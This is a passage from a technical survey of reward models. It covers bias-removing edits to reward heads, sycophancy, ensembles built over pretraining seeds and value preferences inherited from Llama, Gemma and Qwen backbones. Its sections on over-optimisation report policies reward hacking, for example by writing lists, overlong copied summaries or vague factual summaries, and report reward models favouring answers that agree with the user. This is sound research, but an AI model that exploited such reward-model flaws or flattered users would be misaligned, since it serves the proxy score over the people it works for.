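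The table gives accuracy (%) before and after the edit.

| Reward model | α | Targeted patterns | Other patterns | RM-Bench hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 to 85.5 | 73.1 to 77.5 | 56.9 to 62.0 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 to 78.9 | 74.2 to 75.4 | 59.6 to 59.5 |
| GRM, Llama 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 to 82.9 | 84.8 to 84.4 | 53.0 to 56.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 to 92.4 | 85.5 to 86.5 | 69.4 to 70.9 |
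| RM-Mistral, 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 to 90.3 | 72.3 to 76.5 | 44.4 to 65.1 |
| FsfairX, Llama 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 to 87.0 | 75.7 to 76.6 | 50.5 to 54.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 to 84.4 | 91.2 to 89.6 | 54.7 to 61.2 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 to 88.4 | 82.8 to 80.9 | 62.7 to 63.8 |

Accuracy on the targeted patterns rises by an average of 24 points (the paper's text gives 21). Such large gains from changing one vector show that the hidden states already contained much of the information needed to rank the pairs correctly.

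In the paper's results, the edit lowers scores on the other patterns for three of the eight models, by up to 1.9 points, although the text reports an improvement for all eight. Accuracy falls more in some RM-Bench categories. GRM drops from 36.2% to 28.9% on hard mathematics pairs, and the smallest Skywork model drops from 44.2% to 37.1% on hard code pairs.

Ordinary accuracy could fall by more than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues used only RM-Bench's hard pairs, on which a model can score higher simply by penalising elaborate style. The same change could lower accuracy on the easy pairs, as it did for Hong and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues also took RM-Bench results into account when choosing α, so the benchmark isn't a fully independent test.

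As a baseline, Liu and colleagues froze the head and fine-tuned the backbone with LoRA, the opposite of HARVE. The better of two versions, trained on the 157 benchmark pairs and 785 general ones, raised accuracy by about 7 points on the targeted patterns and 2 on the others, compared with 24 and 1 for HARVE. Editing the head was therefore much more effective with this little data, though a longer fine-tuning run might have closed some of the gap. Retraining a linear head on the same pairs with the backbone frozen would be a more informative comparison.

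### Editing the head or projecting the hidden state

Other methods remove a direction from the hidden state before the head reads it, which is called null-space projection. With a linear head, this gives exactly the same scores as editing the head, because a projection matrix is symmetric:

(u − αPu) · h = u · (h − αPh).

Both sides equal u · h − α(Pu) · h. The edit subtracts a multiple of one linear score from another, however many directions the subspace has. ArmoRM's correction for heads that correlate with verbosity has the same form.

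Such an edit can fix a bias only if the hidden state represents the unwanted feature separately from quality. Suppose q is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's stated opinion and 0 if not. Two reward models both compute the score q + 2a. The first has the hidden state (q, a) and the head (1, 2). The second has a hidden state with a single entry, q + 2a, and a head of 1. The two models score every response identically, so no benchmark could distinguish them.

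The table shows the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's score. If the user is wrong, the wrong answer agrees with the user.

| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Either model before the edit | −1 | +3 |
| Separate entries, agreement removed (α = 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Single entry, removed (α = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Single entry, reversed (α = 1.25) | +0.25 | −0.75 |

The edit fixes the error and keeps the correct ranking if agreement and quality have separate entries in the representation. If they share a single entry, removing agreement also removes quality, and reversing it corrects one pair but misranks the other. No linear head on that entry can rank both pairs correctly, so the error has to be fixed in the backbone.

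### Which biases resist removal

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested null-space projection on five reward models. Three are Skywork V2 models on Llama and Qwen backbones, one is an Allen AI model on Llama 3.1 8B, and one is an older DeBERTa model. To find the direction for a bias, they took the average hidden state of responses with the relevant feature and subtracted the average for responses without it.

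The biases involving length and hedging were the easiest to correct. The four newer models penalise long answers, perhaps because their developers overcorrected for the usual bias towards length. Lengthening the correct answers to school mathematics problems lowered the Allen AI model's accuracy from 81.2% to 56.2%, and removing the length direction raised it to 75.5%. Opening a correct answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models, and removing the hedging direction eliminated almost all of this penalty.

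The correction was less effective against bias towards answers in a particular position. It worked well for DeBERTa, which strongly favoured the last option, but often had little effect on the newer models.

These edits reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. No single edit lowered a model's RewardBench 2 score by more than 2.3 points, and the average loss was below one point. The practical benefit was also small. In best-of-64 sampling on mathematics, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

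Whether an edit helps can depend on the backbone. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured the correlation between the reward model's preference for higher confidence and whether it got the question right. Removing the confidence directions from the Skywork model on Qwen3 8B raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the same reward-model training pipeline, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. The directions evidently carried useful information as well as bias in the Llama model.

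Sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, was hard to remove. Averaged over five models and four datasets, the reward models preferred a user's wrong suggestion 44% of the time on questions they could answer correctly. Removing the agreement direction lowered this only to 38%. For the Allen AI model, the rate fell from 52% to 50%.

The edit also made the models less likely to accept good suggestions. When the user suggested the right answer to a question that the reward model had got wrong, acceptance fell from 51% to 27%. Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement and useful information share a direction. But even a perfect edit would lower acceptance, because without the user's suggestion the model returns to its own wrong answer.

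Their classifier test is more direct evidence. They trained linear classifiers on the hidden states and measured AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For length in the Allen AI model, removing one direction lowered AUC from 0.996 to 0.509, so that direction held nearly all the linearly readable information about length. For telling harmful agreement from helpful agreement, AUC was only between 0.49 and 0.77 before they removed anything. This is close to the single-entry case above, since a linear head can't treat the two kinds of agreement differently if the hidden states hardly distinguish them.

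The reward models also give higher scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlations are weak, about 0.1 on average, but reach 0.37 for one pair of models. Removing one direction did not consistently make this style harder to detect.

An edit inside the backbone could remove a feature before later layers mix it with quality. Those layers are nonlinear, so the edit is not equivalent to a new head. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set, to find and suppress features linked to style. This raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models and preserved overall performance. The formatting features were mostly in the early layers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes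 on individual neurons instead. Most of the neurons linked to length were in the query projections, which help determine what each token attends to, while those linked to other biases were often in the feed-forward layers. Length and formatting are surface properties of a text, so these methods may work less well on sycophancy, which depends on whether the user is right.

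## The same preference data on models with different pretraining seeds

Editing a reward head shows what a better readout can do with a given backbone. The reverse test trains reward models on the same preference data, starting from backbones that differ only in their pretraining seed. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google did this in 2023 with T5, an early family of language models, at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. These models are old and small, but such tests are still rare because they require pretraining the same model from scratch several times.

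Each model size had five pretraining runs on the same web corpus. Fine-tuning each run with five seeds gave 25 reward models per task. Two of the tasks use human comparisons. TL;DR has pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and Helpfulness is Anthropic's dataset of assistant replies. The third task rewards news summaries for being consistent with the article, and its reward models learn from labels on single examples instead of comparisons.

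### Equal accuracy, different reward models

The 25 models perform almost identically on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models average 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on Helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The smaller models vary just as little.

Eisenstein and colleagues describe these reward models as underspecified, meaning that many solutions fit the training data and work equally well on similar data but differ elsewhere. In the two-feature example from the start of the report, the heads (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2) all give the only training pair a score gap of 2, so they have the same loss. On the test pair, their gaps are 2, −1 and −4. We could not identify the right head by adding more pairs like the training pair. In a real reward model, the random seed helps determine which solution training reaches.

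### How the models judge each other's choices

The differences were measured by having each reward model pick the best of n responses and the other reward models score its picks. The other models should score a pick highly if it is really better, and lower if it won because of an error specific to the model that picked it. The table gives average scores for the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies.

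| Task and model size | Random response | Best response, scored by the model that picked it | Scored by models with the same pretraining seed | Scored by models with a different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 0.66 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 0.73 | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
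| Helpfulness, 3B | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

On TL;DR, a 3-billion-parameter reward model scores the responses it picks 2.21 points above a random response. The improvement is 1.96 points when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by those from other runs. So about a quarter of the apparent improvement disappears under a reward model with a different pretraining seed, but only a ninth under one with the same seed. Developers commonly check a policy with a second reward model that wasn't used in its training. If both reward models come from the same pretrained model, this check will miss much of the over-optimisation.

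When two reward models from different pretraining runs each pick the best of 16 responses, they agree only 39% to 45% of the time, depending on the task and size. Two models from the same run agree 55% to 70% of the time, and random picks would agree 6% of the time.

Stronger selection increases the disagreement. For the largest TL;DR models, the difference between a model's score for its own picks and the score from models with other pretraining seeds grows from 0.15 at n = 2 to 0.53 at n = 64. The reward models also agree less on how to rank a policy's responses as it trains with reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty is weak and the reward models have different pretraining seeds.

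Eisenstein and colleagues point out that larger models don't close the gap, and the table supports this. But the pretraining seed accounts for less of the gap in larger models. Its share of the total difference falls from 73% at 220 million parameters to 53% at 3 billion on TL;DR, and from 64% to 41% on Helpfulness. Fine-tuning seeds account for the rest, so they seem to matter more in larger models. One possible reason is that all three sizes used the same learning rate, which may have made fine-tuning less stable at 3 billion parameters. The trend comes from only three sizes and may not continue in today's much larger models.

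### Averaging over pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Suppose a model's error on a response is the sum of three independent parts: one that all the models share, with variance C, one from the pretraining run, with variance P, and one from fine-tuning, with variance F. The average score of five models then has an error variance of

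C + (P + F)/5 with five pretraining seeds, and

C + P + F/5 with five fine-tuning seeds on one pretrained model.

For example, if C = 1, P = 2 and F = 1, a single model has an error variance of 4. Averaging over fine-tuning seeds lowers it to 3.2, and averaging over pretraining seeds lowers it to 1.6.

The experiment gave the same ordering. The table shows the percentage of times a larger T5 reward model rated the selected response above an ordinary response from the same policy. Each selected response was again chosen from 64 summaries or 32 replies.

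| Task and model size | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Averaging over pretraining seeds adds 2.5 to 5.8 points, while averaging over fine-tuning seeds adds 1.4 to 2.6. Five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds do about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model, which is similar in size to the five combined.

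The larger T5 judge learned from the same comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge the results of the largest reward models. PaLM 2 rated both kinds of ensemble above single models. The pretraining ensemble was significantly better than the fine-tuning ensemble on TL;DR, but not on Helpfulness.

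In reinforcement learning, pretraining ensembles delayed over-optimisation. With 770-million-parameter reward models on TL;DR, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the T5 judge's score from 1.51 to 1.43 for single models and from 1.66 to 1.56 for the fine-tuning ensemble, but raised it from 1.85 to 2.04 for the pretraining ensemble. With the smallest reward models on Helpfulness, however, even the pretraining ensemble's score fell from 1.75 to 1.22 when the penalty dropped from 0.05 to 0.025.

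### An earlier and more hopeful result

Two months earlier, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five small Pythia reward models. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model, and the seed changed only the head's starting weights and the order of the training data.

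Coste and colleagues combined the reward models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two methods lower a response's reward when the models' scores for it differ. With either of these, they saw no over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. The mean also avoided it with clean labels, but not when they flipped 25% of the training labels. In PPO, the last two methods needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation, while a single reward model needed 0.2 and produced a worse policy.

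The two studies probably differ because they measure quality differently. The gold-and-proxy design can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues could find such errors because they used human comparisons and examined the policies' outputs.

### Errors that every member makes

Several kinds of reward hacking appeared even with pretraining ensembles. After reinforcement learning on Helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but none were nearly as long as these. Policies trained to keep news summaries factual wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less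 that could be wrong.

Averaging can't remove these errors because they belong to C, the part all members share. Some probably come from the comparisons that every member learned from. The lists are harder to explain this way because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. They may come from something the pretraining runs share, such as the corpus or the architecture. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way on text far from the training data.

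In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) treat the members of an ensemble as independent draws from all the reward models that a training procedure could produce. As the ensemble grows, the best policy for its average score approaches the best policy for the average reward model. If that average is biased, adding members brings the policy closer to the best policy for a biased reward.

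Disagreement between members doesn't reveal a shared error either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a shared part c and an independent part u. With J members,

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

The second formula omits the shared part. If five members all score a response at 3, its true quality could be 3, or it could be 1 with every member scoring it 2 too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that we can't distinguish such cases using the members' scores alone, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

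They also estimated that a real ensemble of four reward models and judges from several model families gave about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.56. The true number may be higher than 1.5, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all the others. In a separate test on school mathematics problems with known answers, an ensemble of five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 points more often than single judges did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores did reliably better than the plain mean.

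Even training against judges from different developers may only delay the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned mathematics from the average verdict of four language models, including itself. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average verdict kept improving.

### Ten heads on one backbone

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) used ten heads on one backbone, nearly the opposite of Eisenstein and colleagues' design. They trained a Gemma-2B reward model on about 50,000 comparisons and stopped when the loss reached 0.3. They then froze the backbone, added nine new heads and trained all ten on the same data. In the main text, they describe the result as ten independently trained reward models, but only 20,480 weights differ between them, and all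 ten use the same hidden states.

The heads still disagreed considerably. For the preferred responses in RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4 and reached 14. The score gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied from head to head, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

However, much of this disagreement may be left over from the heads' random starting weights. With a frozen backbone and a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so ten heads trained for long enough on the same data would become identical. These heads trained for only 2,060 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00001, which lets each weight move by about 0.01, while starting weights often have a standard deviation of 0.02. On a hidden state of length 100, such untrained heads would give scores with a variance of 0.02² · 100² = 4. Hong and colleagues measured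 hidden-state lengths of about 90 to 190 in Llama and Qwen models, so 100 is plausible.

Training changes a reward head mainly along directions in which the chosen and rejected responses differ, so the random initial differences between heads remain in other directions. The heads' scores will then differ more for a response whose hidden state is unlike any in the comparisons, which can help identify such responses.

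But they can't detect an error in the hidden states themselves. The difference between two heads' score gaps on responses y and y′ is

(u₁ − u₂) · [h(x,y) − h(x,y′)].

If the backbone gives a good and a bad response the same hidden state, every head gives them the same reward, so no two heads disagree about which is better. Heads can also fail to disagree in the previous section's example, where a single entry of the hidden state holds quality plus twice the agreement with the user. Every head with a positive weight on that entry scores the wrong answer that agrees with the user above the correct one, so the whole ensemble would choose the wrong answer.

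To make reinforcement learning more cautious, Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its reward across heads. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this penalty and 80 with the ordinary one. Of the policies trained with the variance-weighted penalty, 5% ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 29% of the others, while average rewards were not significantly different. But if the variances were about as large as on RewardBench, the weighted penalty was also several times stronger overall. A uniformly stronger penalty might have reduced the risk just as much.

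### Heads compared with separate reward models

Two older studies found that several heads on one backbone work about as well as several reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trained three heads together with a shared 1.3-billion-parameter OPT backbone and compared them with three separately fine-tuned models, taking the lowest of the three scores in both cases. Policies trained against the two ensembles reached similar gold scores, and both ensembles reduced over-optimisation.

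This doesn't conflict with the T5 results, because the three separate models came from the same pretrained model and so formed a fine-tuning ensemble. Neither method could average out errors from pretraining. The gold model was a larger OPT model, which may share some of those errors.

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave each ensemble member its own head and its own LoRA changes to a shared 7-billion-parameter Llama backbone, an intermediate option between separate models and separate heads on one backbone. They expected a fully shared backbone to limit diversity. In best-of-n sampling, separate models and LoRA members did best. On MT-Bench, policies scored 4.16 with separate models, 4.20 with separate heads and 4.35 with LoRA members. With standard errors of 0.10 to 0.14, these differences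 could be due to chance.

An earlier negative result is consistent with this. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to the reward model's error, and using it to choose which comparisons people should label next brought no significant improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the ensemble members all came from the same pretrained model, which the 2022 paper had suggested as a possible reason.

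### What each seed changes

None of these designs isolates a single cause, because each seed changes several things at once.

| Ensemble | Pretrained backbone | Backbone's changes during preference training | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds | Differs | Differ | Differs |
| Fine-tuning seeds | Same | Differ | Differs |
| Heads on a frozen backbone | Same | Same | Differs |

Varying the fine-tuning seed therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the head. A different starting head or data order also changes the updates to the backbone, so two fine-tuned models can end up with different features. In the T5 results, the share of disagreement that comes from fine-tuning may be due to the backbone, the head or both.

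The pretraining seed determined both the T5 models' initial weights and which part of the corpus each model was trained on, since no run got through the whole corpus. Any effect of the seed could therefore come from the different text or from initial weights that led training to a different solution.

*PolyPythias* (2025) provides 50 pretraining runs of small Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Its standard seeds change both the initial weights and the data order, but a few additional 160-million-parameter runs were meant to change only one at a time. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used those additional runs and found that which training data matter most may depend somewhat more on data order than on initial weights.

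That comparison now looks unreliable. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked the earliest saved versions of the models and found that those supposed to differ in their initial weights share both initial weights and data order. Their similar results therefore don't show that initial weights matter little. Nobody seems to have trained reward models on pretraining runs that properly separate the effects of initial weights and data order, so the T5 experiment shows that the pretraining run matters, but not which part of it.

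## The same preference data on Llama, Gemma and Qwen

The T5 models in the previous section differed only in their pretraining seed. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models come from three companies (Meta, Google and Alibaba) and differ in corpus, tokenizer, architecture and instruction tuning. Training reward models from them on the same comparisons shows how much these differences still matter after preference training, but not which ones matter, because they all vary at once.

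### Scoring every one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple way to compare what reward models favour. Ten public reward models each scored every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This takes one pass through the network per token, or about 128,000 passes for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma 2 model. The exhaustive search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, whereas sampling from a language model finds only answers that the model is likely to write.

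The researchers looked most closely at two of the three GRMs in the group, which are reward models that keep predicting text during preference training. These two had the same developer and the same preference data. On Gemma 2 2B, the highest scores went mostly to forms of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope", while the lowest went mainly to slurs and words for violence. On Llama 3.2 3B, "freedom" scored highest, and the lowest scores went mainly to fragments of computer code.

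Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this is because such words appear mostly in rejected responses in the preference data. That seems plausible, since both models were trained on the same comparisons and could easily have learned the same error from them. Those comparisons alone can't explain a difference between the backbones.

The evidence from all ten models together was weaker. Sharing a base model explained 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. But in a regression that also included their positions on the RewardBench leaderboard, the coefficient for the base model was 0.05, compared with 0.69 for leaderboard position. The two predictors overlap heavily, since three of the four Gemma-based models were in the top five and all six Llama-based ones were between 10th and 20th place. The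 regression is therefore weak evidence of how large the base model's effect is.

### Agency and communion

The same group's follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured the difference with word lists that psychologists had validated. Agency words concern a person's own goals, such as "success", "freedom" and "ability". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friends". The researchers scored these words with the same ten reward models on 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For each model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words on each list.

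When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal rules out the possibility that each family just gives higher scores to certain words, whatever the question.

The families' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks are roughly normally distributed, a random result from the family with the higher average is higher than a random result from the other about 61% of the time, so the families overlap a lot.

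Llama-based reward models favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

The researchers also tested words for five moral concerns: authority, fairness, care, loyalty and sanctity. For care, the difference between families reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing instead of the best, as it had for agency and communion. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference stayed in the same direction, so it may reflect how each family scores particular words rather than a difference in values.

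Model family and size are hard to separate in the survey, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 or 8 billion. Developers also trained the models differently. The Skywork models are a better comparison, because *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes training Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B on the same 80,000 pairs with randomly initialised heads. A random head has no preferences from pretraining, so anything these reward models inherited must have come through the backbone.

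The prompts are narrow too, since all 54 are rewordings of two questions. The answers are single words, unlike the long responses in preference data. Christian and colleagues had earlier used a gradient-guided search to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, which showed similar patterns. That is some evidence that the results extend beyond single words, but it doesn't show that a Llama-based reward model would prefer more individualistic advice in a full conversation. The follow-up paper argues that the differences would carry over to language models trained on these rewards, but the researchers didn't train any to check.

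### The same difference before preference training

If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they started from should have it too. The researchers measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 nouns from the two lists. On prompts about the best thing, Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma did, and the pattern again reversed for the worst thing. It appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so at least part of the difference arose before instruction tuning.

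They then looked for the largest differences without choosing words in advance. For any two language models, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is ln q − ln p, up to a constant and a scale. It has the same form as an implicit reward, although neither model was trained from the other.

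In practice, the plain log-ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR):

MWLR = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p).

The table shows how this works with made-up probabilities.

| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | ln q − ln p | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk that neither model would write | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 | 0.000000003 |
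| An answer that both models sometimes give | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| An answer that only Llama gives | 0.001 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 1.56 |

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer such prompts with ten words related to authority, then compared it with the original model. With the chat format used in training, those ten words had the ten highest MWLR scores. Weighting by q alone worked equally well, but MWLR has the advantage that swapping the two models changes only its sign.

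When Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were compared on the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest MWLR of their 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, just above a Markdown symbol for bold text. Other tokens fit the pattern less well. For example, Llama favours "Friend" sixth most, though friendship is a communion word. Many of the other high-scoring tokens are only the beginnings of words, such as "Un" and "Har", and a one-token measure doesn't show which words they would become.

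The result held for larger models. In all 21 pairings of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), "Freedom" scored above "Love", and "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. The pairings are not independent tests, because they reuse the same few models and all use one prompt.

The gap also grew with model size, which the paper interprets as the effect getting stronger. With Llama 3.2 3B held fixed, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 to 0.83 to 1.29 as Gemma grew from 2 to 9 to 27 billion parameters. Since Llama's probabilities didn't change, the larger Gemma models must have given "Freedom" lower probability. This may only mean that larger models put more probability on their most likely answer. In the made-up example, reducing p from 0.1 to 0.001 more than triples the MWLR, even though other answers were already more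 likely under Gemma at 0.1.

### Training on identical comparisons

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, in pairs, from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Within each pair, they used the same data, Bradley-Terry loss and hyperparameters, including rank-32 LoRA and two passes through the data. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork and the others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 from Unified-Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search.

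In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stayed roughly constant. As the models moved towards each other, the Gemma model ranked agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model ranked "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower.

The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, during the first pass through the data, so the second pass did little to close it. If the learning rate fell during training, as it often does, that could partly explain why.

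The gap was smaller in the runs with more comparisons, and it took about 100,000 to remove most of it. Whether the comparisons came from Skywork or Unified-Feedback made little difference. The runs with more data also trained for more steps, so the experiment doesn't strictly separate their effects, but the Skywork result suggests that extra steps on the same data aren't enough.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. After 106,000 comparisons of Skywork training, its gap with the Llama model had not narrowed and may have widened. The figure of 100,000 is therefore specific to one pair of small models. The plots also use a single prompt, and the seeds were fixed, so it's unclear how much the gap would vary from run to run. The T5 experiments suggest that such variation can be considerable.

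Studies of language models other than reward models have mixed results on how long such differences last. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a psychological model of polite speech to track how open models weigh competing values during reinforcement learning. Values shifted a lot early in training, but the base model and its pretraining data had longer-lasting effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method.

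In contrast, *where do llm values come from* reports large changes after pretraining. It followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through its training stages, using about 44,000 questions that each set one value against another. The model's ranking of 265 values changed most during instruction tuning and DPO and least during the final reinforcement learning. Much of the change seemed to reflect how readily the model refuses requests.

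These findings are compatible. Training can change a model's values substantially without removing its differences from another model, because both models may change in the same direction. The Olmo study followed a single model, so it couldn't measure such differences.

### How a preference could carry over

None of these experiments locates the inherited preference inside the network, but the mathematics of a linear head suggests one way it could arise. If the hidden states stay fixed, each training pair changes the score gap between "love" and "freedom" by

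η · g · [h(love) − h(freedom)] · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. Few comparisons in a typical dataset have anything to do with whether love is greater than freedom. The gap still changes with every pair, by an amount that depends on which word's hidden state looks more like those of chosen responses. That similarity comes from the backbone. This is also how Li and colleagues' heads came to favour short or long responses after training on captions of mostly equal length.

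This explains how two backbones could lead to different preferences, but not why the preferences match the language models' probabilities. One possible reason is that hidden states encode how likely a text is, and reward models learn to favour likely text because chosen responses tend to be fluent. Each reward model would then favour the answers its own base model would give.

Christian and colleagues found that reward models tend to give more common words higher scores, which fits this explanation. Positive words are more common in English, but after the researchers adjusted for whether a word is positive or negative, the effect was still significant in five of the ten models on the "greatest thing" prompt and in eight on the "worst thing" prompt.

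Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text written by their own base model. They collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank them. Each of these three groups ranked responses from its own base model, or a closely related model, higher than the other groups did. Because all the groups ranked the same responses, differences in quality can't explain this. The preference was slight, but it also appeared among reward models trained on the same preference data.

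A direct test would look for the difference between agency and communion in the hidden states. For example, researchers could remove the direction that separates the two lists, as Fein and colleagues did for length and hedging, and see whether the gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model closes. Existing tools can trace such a preference through the layers. Nadaf found that a Skywork model's preference between two responses becomes fixed, on average, only about 90% of the way through the layers of its Llama 3.1 8B backbone. But both reward models in that study have Llama backbones, so it doesn't compare model families.

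### Preserving features and preserving values

The gap between Llama and Gemma was also large in GRMs that had learned from more than 630,000 comparisons, about six times the number that removed most of the gap in the researchers' own models. GRM's text loss may preserve useful features, but also whatever makes one base model more likely to write "freedom" and another "love". If so, a method that makes reward models more accurate on unfamiliar text would also make them keep more of their base model's values.

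The evidence for this is only suggestive. The GRMs differ from the researchers' models in data and training procedure as well as in the text loss, and there is no ordinary reward model trained on the same 630,000 comparisons. The paper says the question needs more targeted experiments. The simplest would be to repeat the controlled runs with and without the text loss. The same question applies to ANCHOR, which penalises any change from the pretrained hidden states.

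The two reward models in the original example, which put "love" and "freedom" first, were both GRMs, so they may differ more than ordinary reward models would.

### The starting model and accuracy

There is no right answer to whether love is greater than freedom, so a reward model that inherits a preference between them isn't necessarily wrong. Benchmarks with right answers show whether the starting model also affects how well a reward model judges responses.

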